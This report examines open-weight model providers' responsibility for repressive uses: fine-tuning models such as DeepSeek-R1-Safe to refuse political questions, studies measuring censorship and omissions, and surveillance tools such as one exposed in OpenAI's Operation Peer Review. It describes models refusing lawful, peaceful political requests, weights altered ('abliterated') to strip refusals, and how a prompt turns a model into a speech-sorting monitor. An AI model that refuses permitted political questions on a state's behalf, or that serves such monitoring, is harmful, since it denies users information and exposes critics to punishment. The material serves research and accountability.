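# Responsibilities of Open-Weight Model Providers for Repressive Downstream Uses

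## Open-weight models, the parties and the uses in question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter, whether or not its data and code are public. The provider, meaning the developer that trains and publishes the model, usually has no contact with most of its users. Some users work for governments or for firms that sell to governments, and researchers have documented cases in which they used open models to censor or monitor political speech. It is an open question how much responsibility the provider bears for these uses. The provider did not order them, may not know that the systems involved exist and cannot switch those systems off, but it did choose to publish the model and set the terms of its release.

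### What a download contains

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's briefing for companies, describes the weights as the numerical settings that shape how a model responds. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can run the model on a suitable computer with freely available software, without needing anything more from the developer.

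A model can have open weights without being open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Scientists need that information to reproduce a model, but its absence hardly matters to a censor, who can use the weights without it.

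A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, which receive the user's text and send back an answer. The company can therefore keep logs, filter requests, and detect and close an account that has asked ten thousand times whether a post insults the president. Users can evade some of this control by giving false names or buying access through a reseller. A downloaded model runs outside the developer's app or programming interface (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*), so the provider sees no prompts and has no account to close.

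Describing the same change from the customer's side, Cooley says that an organisation running a model on its own machines takes over access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content. This means more work for a bank or hospital, but also a real gain in privacy. It also means that a ministry using a model to get critical posts taken down is responsible for preventing its own misuse.

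Some companies run open models on their own servers and sell access to them, which Cooley calls managed inference. Such a company can monitor its customers and refuse them service much as the owner of a closed model can, but a customer it refuses can still download the weights.

### Changing a model and instructing it

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Someone collects pairs of inputs and desired answers, runs the inputs through the model, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The mathematics is the same as in the original training, but the scale is far smaller. A common shortcut reduces the computation further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small file of extra numbers, called an adapter. If the examples pair questions about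 a banned party with polite refusals, the model learns to refuse such questions, and it will often refuse related questions that weren't in the examples.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The operator writes standing instructions in ordinary language, and the software places them before every input. These instructions might tell the model to say whether a post criticises the government and to name the official it mentions. A general-purpose model can already do this because it learned to distinguish complaints from praise and to identify names when it was trained on ordinary text. Shops use the same skills to sort customer reviews.

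A repressive use may need only a prompt. This is easy to overlook because much of the worry about open models concerns people who remove safety training or add dangerous knowledge, which both require changing the weights. A ministry that sorts posts by political attitude may be running the provider's model exactly as published. In that case, there is no altered version to find, and the provider would not consider the model to be malfunctioning.

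### From publication to a ministry's server

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron and uploads its weights to a hosting platform, a website that stores models and distributes copies. The company is the provider. The largest hosting platform is Hugging Face, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. The platform hosting Heron did not train the model, but it can take down the model's page, and it counts the downloads.

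A small firm in another country downloads Heron and fine-tunes it on text in the national language, which Heron handled badly. The firm is a modifier, a third party that changes a published model. It has no political purpose and uploads the result under a new name for anyone to use.

A contractor then downloads the modified version and builds it into a dashboard that collects social media posts, labels each one by topic and attitude, and ranks the accounts that post most. The interior ministry buys the dashboard and installs it on a server in its own building. Both are deployers, organisations that put a model to use, because the contractor wrote the prompt and the ministry decides what happens to the people at the top of the ranking.

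Heron's provider has seen one download by the modifier, among thousands of others. The contractor took its copy from the modifier's page, so that download does not appear in Heron's count. The provider has no contract with the ministry and will not learn that the ministry uses the model unless the contractor or a journalist discloses it. Even if the hosting platform deleted both pages, the model would keep running on the server in the basement.

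The first half of this chain is ordinary business. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) traced 19 models that six companies had released in Japan by the end of July 2025, each built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family or from its rival DeepSeek. The earliest, nekomata-7b, came out in December 2023, four months after the Qwen model it was built on. By early August 2025, the 19 models had about 133,500 downloads in total. Ito and Takaguchi could list only what the companies had published, and they note that other firms had built Qwen or DeepSeek models into internal systems that are not publicly listed. They also found that some of the Japanese models kept traces of the original's political refusals, so a provider's choices can carry over into models that others build on its work.

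Real chains can also be shorter than Heron's. A ministry with competent engineers can download the original model and write its own prompt, without a modifier or contractor. The provider also sometimes knows the deployer. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own cloud platform to business customers in markets that include Southeast Asia and Africa. A provider that rents out the servers has a named customer whom it bills under a contract, so its position is much closer to that of a closed-model company.

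### What counts as political content control

Every large platform removes posts, and every state forbids some speech, so "censorship" is too loose a word to build on. Political content control here means suppressing, steering or monitoring political expression that international human rights law protects. The law in question is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, and it lets a state restrict that freedom only on conditions. The Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that oversees the treaty, explained those conditions in its General Comment No. 34 of 2011. A restriction has to meet all of them:

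- Legality. A public law must provide for the restriction, precisely enough that people can tell what it forbids and officials cannot apply it as they please.
- Legitimate aim. The restriction must serve one of the aims that Article 19 lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity. The state must show a specific threat, and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat.
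- Proportionality. The restriction must be the least intrusive one that would do the job, and it must not sweep in a mass of harmless speech along with the harmful.

A government can satisfy its own statute book and still fail this test. Chinese rules for generative AI services, which Ito and Takaguchi quote, forbid content that damages the "national image", and no such aim appears in Article 19. (China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The test serves here as a definition, and it can sort uses in countries that the treaty does not bind.)

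Two examples show the difference between political content control and ordinary moderation. Suppose a platform instructs Heron to flag posts that threaten to kill a named election official. A clear criminal law forbids such threats, the official's life is at stake, and removing the threats leaves everyone free to criticise the official. Now suppose the platform instructs Heron to flag every post saying that the same official rigged the count. Some of those posts may be false and even defamatory, but deleting all of them without checking which are true is neither necessary nor proportionate.

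In the second example, a platform uses Heron to catch messages that imitate the tax office to steal card numbers, which is a narrow measure against theft. If the tax office then has the platform use Heron to catch posts accusing its staff of taking bribes, under a law that bans "false information" without defining it, the restriction fails on legality. It probably also fails on aim, because protecting an office from embarrassment is not one of the listed aims.

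In both examples, the model and the server stay the same and only one sentence of the prompt changes. A provider could not distinguish the permitted use from the forbidden one by inspecting Heron's weights before release, however carefully.

Monitoring belongs in the definition even though a system that only reads and sorts posts deletes nothing. People who believe the police keep a list of critics tend to say less, and the list makes critics easier to arrest. Article 17 of the Covenant also protects privacy against arbitrary or unlawful interference, and United Nations human rights bodies apply much the same test of legality, necessity and proportionality to surveillance.

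The test is sometimes hard to apply. Restricting rumours during a riot, or praise for an armed group, may pass or fail depending on facts that courts argue over for years and that a provider in another country will rarely have. Many other cases are clear. The Human Rights Committee has said that no aim on the list can justify silencing people for advocating multi-party democracy or human rights, so a system built to find such people fails the test.

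### How widely open models circulate

Hugging Face held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of the platform's autumn report. The platform's summer report, as summarised by the financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, found that 1.5% of the models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads each. A small number of providers therefore supply most of the models people use.

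Alibaba leads them by a wide margin. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 by the time of the summer report, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to a China Daily article reprinted by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba reports more than 3 billion downloads. China Daily describes that figure as a running total across all platforms, but Rai assigns it to the previous six months, so the Hugging Face count is safer to use.

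Qwen's lead is as clear in derivatives, the altered or repackaged versions that modifiers publish. The summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models and, as quoted by Constellation Research, put Qwen's growth at roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day. By the end of November, Qwen's total had passed 170,000. Many of these are only compressed copies that run on smaller machines. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) left out the most common kinds of repackaging and counted only derivatives of about 1,500 main language models. Qwen still led on that stricter count, as the starting point for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta's Llama family.

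Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night keeps adding to the total. Undercounting matters more here. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment can register as a single download if the operator copies the model to its own machines and never downloads it again. A national monitoring system could therefore have the same download count as one student trying the model. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that no central source has the full picture of where open models have gone, and that holds for the providers as well. Modifiers can be just as hard to locate. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads on its platform to models from individuals or from scattered groups with no clear home country.

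Other measures confirm that people use these models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Users also give up little quality by choosing open models. The autumn report, as summarized by 凤凰网, put the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, though the gap in scientific work was much wider. Labelling posts by political attitude is far easier than the tasks on which open and closed models still differ, so a ministry that loses its account with a closed-model company can switch to an open model.

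Four instruments affect what a provider must or should do about repressive uses. The first is human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for harm to people's rights, including harm its customers do. The second is the licence, in which the provider can make a ban on repressive uses a condition of using the weights. The third is export controls, which let a government require a permit before certain technology goes abroad, sometimes because of what the buyer intends to do with it. The fourth is the lawsuit, in which people who have already suffered the harm ask a court to hold the supplier liable.

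## Training an open model to avoid forbidden political subjects

Someone who modifies an open model can train it further to refuse political questions it used to answer, or to answer ones it used to refuse.

### How a modifier changes what a chatbot will say

Suppose a company wants to turn Heron into a public chatbot that will not discuss a banned opposition party. It chose Heron because the model works well in the national language, runs on the company's own machines and has a licence that allows changes.

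Most of the work goes into writing the training examples. The company collects questions about the party in as many wordings as it can think of, and writes the answer it wants to each. Some answers are plain refusals, while others change the subject, direct the user to a government website, or give the official position as if nobody disputed it. The company also needs harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones, paired with ordinary helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse too much. Pan and Xu may have encountered this problem in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). When they asked a DeepSeek model for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

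Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate the examples. Many modifiers then add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one question, a person or a scoring program rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This helps with questions the examples don't cover.

Finally, the company tests the model on questions not used in training. It asks forbidden questions directly and then inside a story or role-play. It also checks that the model still answers harmless questions and has not become worse at arithmetic or coding.

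*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports results from before and after one such project. A team at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, fine-tuned all seven models in DeepSeek's R1 series on about 50,000 examples. Some examples covered risky subjects, and the rest were worked reasoning problems, included to preserve the models' reasoning ability. The team then used a Chinese safety test that covers discrimination and commercial offences as well as political "values". On questions that the models should refuse, the average refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. (The paper's text gives the gain as 18.39%, but its table shows 8.39 points.) In a multiple-choice part of the test, the largest R1 model improved most at recognising incitement to separatism, by 72 points. Scores in mathematics, science and coding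 changed by at most five points. Fine-tuning on this scale shifted the models' behaviour with little effect on their other abilities, though they still did not refuse almost a third of the questions they should have refused.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

China Unicom called its version of the largest model DeepSeek-R1-Safe. In September 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei and Zhejiang University announced a separate, better-known model with the same name. It was also based on R1, which DeepSeek had published that January. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

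Zhejiang University and Huawei's project page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, lists four steps: data, supervised training, reinforcement learning and testing. The team based its training examples, in Chinese and English, on Chinese and foreign law and on "core values". The examples contained both a safe reply and written reasoning about safety for the model to imitate.

Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its own Ascend AI chips, Reuters reported. Neither DeepSeek nor its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who studied at Zhejiang University, had any apparent involvement. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

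All the published scores come from Huawei. The company said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" in ordinary use against common harms, a category that combines toxic speech, incitement to illegal acts and politically sensitive content. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reports 14 types of harm. When testers disguised their requests with invented scenarios, role-play or coded text, the success rate fell to 40%, or slightly more according to Jackson. Huawei reported an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8 to 15% higher than the scores of several other models, including the original R1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It said the model lost less than 1% of its general ability.

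The score for ordinary use combines politics with other harms, so it does not show how completely the model avoids politics alone. The drop to 40% matters less for censorship than it would for instructions for making a weapon, because one person with those instructions can do great harm, whereas a censor has largely succeeded once people who ask plain questions get no answer. If Huawei's comparison with other models is in percentage points, the original R1 scored about 68 to 75% on the same test, so much of the restraint was there before Huawei's training.

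Huawei and the university published the new weights on ModelScope and other sites. Running the model takes at least eight of Huawei's AI servers, which is too many for hobbyists, but a large company or a ministry can now start from R1-Safe and add further limits of its own.

### What Chinese law requires of a public chatbot

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover every generative AI service offered to the public in China, including those from foreign companies. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet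 regulator, before it launches. Local law can therefore require restrictions on speech that Article 19 of the Covenant forbids. Human rights standards address this conflict directly.

A technical standard from February 2024 turned these phrases into pass marks, which Ito and Takaguchi set out:

| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions in a test round | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
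| Generating content | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | 90% or more acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | 95% or more refused |
| Questions to answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | 5% or fewer refused |

A successor standard has applied since November 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute on Asia, describes the same 90% and 5% thresholds and a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The 5% ceiling on refusing harmless test questions is meant to stop companies from making their chatbots refuse every awkward question. But CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so a chatbot can pass and still refuse many innocent questions that touch on a sensitive subject.

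The duties fall on whoever offers the service to the public, so a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's open model is responsible for what the chatbot says. Under the 2024 standard, such a company also had to use a base model that its developer had already filed with the regulator. These requirements create a market for models like DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which bring a chatbot closer to the pass marks before its operator does any work.

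Some of this compliance leaves the model's weights unchanged. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has described cleaning its training data, screening users' words and checking the model's output, and the last two can run on a company's own servers. The rules on training text do affect the weights. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or harmful", and it may not train on material that China blocks, including Wikipedia.

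By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS. The regulator also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign in which one company, Baichuan, stopped using questionable data sources and another, 360, improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. These duties don't apply to a firm that downloads a Chinese model and serves customers only in Brazil, although the model may have been developed under them.

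### Measuring refusal and omission

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025 and repeated them in up to 100 separate conversations with each model. They took the questions from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked Wikipedia pages. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

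About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Liu was a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for an end to one-party rule in China and was imprisoned there. Some of these false answers were worse than refusals, because a reader who had never heard of Liu, for example, would have no reason to doubt the description.

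A high refusal rate may only mean that a model is cautious. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate caution from censorship by reducing 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to their topics and asking seven models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal as censorship because the question contained no harmful request, and they found some censorship in most of the models.

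Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, have the cleaner design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in the invented place. General caution cannot explain that gap. For example, Moonshot's Kimi wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. American models had a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

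The refusals also resembled censorship on Chinese social media, where scholars have found that censors care more about organising than about complaint. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of those that would help people act together. They refused more than half of the requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. Yet they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such criticism, the three that accepted the whole task correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95% of the time, which shows that they could tell criticism from mobilisation.

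Counting refusals misses answers that deflect the question or leave out facts. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their answers, up from 2% in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels or hedging until the answer was useless. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured omissions in 156,486 answers in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted an omission if 80% of the models mentioned something, such as an accusation that the person had committed a crime, and one model left it out.

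Only 3.3% of answers were refusals, which is unsurprising for a request as mild as "tell me about" someone. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Two Russian models did the same with Russian-born figures, and Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. The omission results are especially uncertain for China, because the models agreed on any accusation or praise relating to crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born there, and most of the models used to set the standard were Western.

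These limits also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories and counted the answers in which official Chinese rhetoric replaced discussion of the country. On the ten most sensitive topics, this happened in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. Kimi's answer to a question about how Australia viewed the international order soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The problem varies widely between providers, and Qwen's rate was around 14% in both languages. CEIAS asked each question once and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between languages.

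The language effect extends beyond Chinese companies' models. In two audits of commercial models, *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The paper links this to state-controlled media in the training text, which can bias a model without any decision by its developer. None of these studies proves that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu come closest with ChatGLM, which refused least and dates from before the Measures took effect, but they note that its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

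### Whether the limits pass to derivatives

A derivative model inherits a restriction only if the restriction is in the weights. Noels and colleagues offer a rough way to tell. An error message, or the same stock sentence in reply to very different questions, suggests a separate filter on the company's servers, which derivatives don't inherit. A refusal in varied wording suggests fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves. Qwen's refusals were mostly of this kind. CEIAS also cites a study that still found censorship when R1 ran on local machines instead of DeepSeek's servers.

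Ito and Takaguchi tested whether derivative models inherit refusals from their base models. They put 300 questions from a Chinese test set, all on subversion, national security and separatism, to 25 models and counted the answers containing stock phrases of refusal or reservation. Seventeen Chinese models produced such phrases in 40.7% of answers on average, compared with 11.7% for four Japanese derivatives of Qwen and 5.8% for four of Meta's Llama models.

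Two of the Japanese derivatives scored zero, one scored 11% and one 35.7%. The 11% is hard to interpret, since one of the Llama models reached 21.3% and many of the questions ask for help with spreading falsehoods, which any cautious model might decline. The wording of the answers is better evidence that the limits remained. The derivative with 11% called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. The one with 35.7% called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Three companies had trained the four models further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not establish why this removed the limits from two of them but not the others. The questions and answers were in Chinese, so the companies' Japanese customers may rarely have seen such responses. Still, some of the 19 derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi traced were registered as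 "domestic base models" in a programme backed by the Japanese government.

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, is more pessimistic. They examined models from ten companies, both Chinese originals and models that others had built on them, and found none completely free of what the Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion. They use the term to mean carefully selecting what people hear as well as withholding facts. Their study is qualitative, so it shows that the slant is present but not how often a user would meet it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the report, but the tests and conclusions are the researchers' own.

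They also report that after R1 appeared, developers published "abliterated" versions, with weights altered to suppress refusals. These versions answered, but their answers still followed the official line. This makes sense technically, because removing refusals does not change the account of Tibet or Taiwan that the model learned in training.

The American search company Perplexity went further in February 2025 with R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to give factual answers on subjects that China censors, and it published the weights as well. It used the ordinary method of collecting questions, writing the answers it wanted and training on them, much as Huawei did later for the opposite purpose. Replacing answers should work better than suppressing refusals, but only for subjects that the person modifying the model thinks to include. Someone preparing examples about the 1989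 Tiananmen massacre could easily miss the question about Australia.

Modifiers outside China have also added political limits. Colville and colleagues mention local adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. A political limit in a modified model may therefore come from the provider or the modifier, and a user whose request is refused usually cannot tell which.

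### Which limits the provider answers for

It would be unfair to blame DeepSeek for what Huawei and Zhejiang University added to R1. Huawei and the university wrote the examples, decided what the model should refuse and supplied the chips. Without R1, they could have followed the same four steps with Qwen or another open model. DeepSeek supplied a capable model and permission to change it, and Perplexity received both on the same terms. If publishing an adaptable model were enough for blame, every open-weight provider would be responsible for every political limit that others added later, even providers that had tried to avoid such limits in their own models.

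DeepSeek trained R1 and published it with refusals on political subjects built in, so a firm in Osaka or Nairobi that builds on the model gets those refusals without asking for them. Chinese law explains why DeepSeek's service in China needs them. It explains less well why they are in a model released worldwide, because a company can meet at least some of the legal requirements with filters on its own servers.

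The evidence only partly supports the argument a provider might make that anyone who dislikes the limits can remove them. Two of the four Japanese derivatives showed no refusals, but the "abliterated" versions of R1 still gave the official line. A small firm adapting a model for Japanese customer service is also unlikely to test it on Chinese politics. It would be reasonable to expect the provider to tell people who modify the model about limits it trained in deliberately.

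Open weights make it easier to work out who added a restriction. Anyone with suitable hardware can ask the original model and the derivative the same questions. Refusals that appear in both probably came from the original, and the modifier probably added any new ones. This comparison is useful because, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, the R1 models already refused 60.5% of the test's forbidden questions before China Unicom changed anything. The method fails when the restriction is outside the weights, in the deployer's system prompt or in a filter on its server. CEIAS had this problem even with well-known models. It accessed them through OpenRouter, which relies on various hosting companies, and could not tell whether the official rhetoric came from the models or from something the hosts had added.

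## Using an open model to monitor and sort political speech

DeepSeek-R1-Safe limits what a chatbot tells its users, but an open model can also read what people write and pass some of it to censors or the police. Outsiders can't test such a system by asking it questions, because the public can't interact with it. Most of what researchers know comes from leaks, official documents and operators who exposed their work by also using ChatGPT.

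### What each party supplies

A program copies posts from social networks, and the interior ministry's dashboard, which is built on Heron, sends each post to the model with the contractor's instructions. Heron returns a few words in a fixed format, such as the topic, the attitude to the government and any place or time the post mentions. The software stores these labels, adds them up for each account and raises an alert when a topic starts to spread. An official looks at the top of the resulting list and decides whether to have a post deleted, open a file on its author or send someone to the author's home.

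The contractor supplies the software and the instructions, while the ministry supplies the list of unwelcome subjects and the power to punish. Heron's provider supplies only the ability to interpret text, which used to be the hard part to automate. A keyword search for "march" finds recipes posted in March and misses an invitation to "go for a walk together" outside parliament. The alternative was a classifier, a model trained to sort text into fixed categories. Its makers had to collect thousands of labelled examples and retrain it whenever the categories changed. With a language model, the contractor can change the categories by rewriting a sentence in the instructions.

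Demand for monitoring public opinion in China predates open-weight models. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, traces the country's "public opinion monitoring" industry to a 2007 scandal over slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi province, when anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. State media, universities and private firms began selling reports on what people were saying, and by 2013 local governments made up 57% of the clients. According to a guide published in English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's internet regulator now encourages government offices at every level to use AI models, partly to make surveillance more effective. The guide does not recommend a particular model.

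### Operation Peer Review

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes the clearest published case of an open model in a monitoring tool. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had banned a group of accounts. It concluded that the users were probably in China because they wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese business hours.

Some of these users had ChatGPT write and polish sales pitches for a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool took in posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. It looked for conversations about Chinese politics and society, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that findings had already been sent to Chinese embassies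 and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in countries including the United States, Germany and Britain. The group also asked ChatGPT to translate screenshots, some of which showed announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, and to write comments about Chinese dissident organisations.

A separate account in the group asked for help with the tool's code. The code most often named "llama3.1:8b" as the model doing the analysis and writing, run through Ollama, a free program that downloads open models and runs them on the user's own computer. In Ollama's catalogue, that name refers to the standard chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to about five gigabytes and able to run on a good laptop.

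The evidence for these claims varies in strength. OpenAI observed the code and the model's name in it. The descriptions of the tool's purpose and customers come from a sales pitch, whose writers had reason to exaggerate. It is only an inference that anyone ran the tool on real posts, because OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on its own models.

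OpenAI's account gives no evidence that anyone had fine-tuned Llama. Someone could have saved an altered model under the standard name, but prompting the unmodified model would have been enough for this job.

OpenAI wrote that judging the operation's impact would require information from others, including operators of open-source models. Meta probably had no such information, since Ollama distributes its own copies of Llama and Meta may not even have counted the download. OpenAI knew about the tool only because the tool's makers turned to OpenAI for a better model to fix their code and improve their English. OpenAI banned them, which ended that help, but it could not stop them from using their copy of Llama.

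Other users have since asked ChatGPT for similar help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" to find extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. OpenAI could not confirm that either system existed, and neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

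OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a request that came closer to a full design. A user asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. The account's vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the user worked for.

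### Local models in "cyber special operations"

The most direct testimony that Chinese police use open models comes from one ChatGPT user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. This person had ChatGPT edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to silence critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. The status reports described 300 operators in the user's province and equivalent teams in other provinces. The operators' methods included fake accounts, forged documents and false complaints meant to get dissidents suspended from social networks.

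The reports also described teams systematically using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork. The teams appeared to rely on open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, run on their own machines. One monthly report said teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in images.

OpenAI could not confirm the user's claims about the models, but investigators did find traces of other things the user described. One status report said that the operation had launched a hashtag attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and investigators found that rare hashtag online from late October 2025, alongside cartoons on the report's themes. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and such obituaries had circulated in 2023. These matches make the claims about the models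 somewhat more credible. Still, "experimented with" does not establish daily use, and nothing connects a particular model to a particular victim. For instance, the user described the arrest of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but OpenAI's account does not explain how the police found her.

The June report repeats the point about local Chinese models without adding evidence for it. It does add OpenAI's inference that one of the two groups it had banned was a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments. Such a company, like the contractor in the Heron example, is another business between the provider and the state.

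OpenAI competes with Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and presents its products as "democratic AI", so its choice of cases to publish calls for some caution. A larger problem is that OpenAI can only see people who use ChatGPT, so a police unit that does all its work on a local copy of Qwen would never appear in these reports.

### The leaked dataset

Leaked files show part of how such a system works, but not who built it. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a large collection of files on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices, a citizen media site, reports that the collection is 300 gigabytes and includes 133,000 pieces of content. The content that China Media Project examined consisted of articles, each with the same instruction to a language model. It told the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and sort the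 article into one of 38 categories, for use in public opinion monitoring.

Most of the categories, such as sport and culture, would suit any news website. Military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. Social developments include "livelihood contradictions" and emergencies. The description of current affairs contains the list's only explicit example, Taiwan's political situation. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024, and one advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

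China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, which answered with a category in a format other software can read. A general chatbot could therefore sort articles from a prompt. Results on the leaked articles were inconsistent, and stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both "social developments" and "current affairs."

The files and the instruction's wording, including its stated monitoring purpose, are observed, but almost everything else is inferred. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had produced the data or that a regulator had chosen the categories, and the leak does not show which model did the sorting or whether it was open. The labels may also have been meant for training another model, since "data annotator" usually means someone who prepares training examples. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at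 the University of California, Berkeley, told Global Voices that if a model were trained on such instructions, it would make state control of information more efficient and more fine-grained.

### Minority languages

How well a system monitors speech depends on how well its model understands the language. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle China's minority languages poorly. The country has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to make a good commercial model in their languages profitable. Many of them therefore write posts that the main censorship systems cannot filter.

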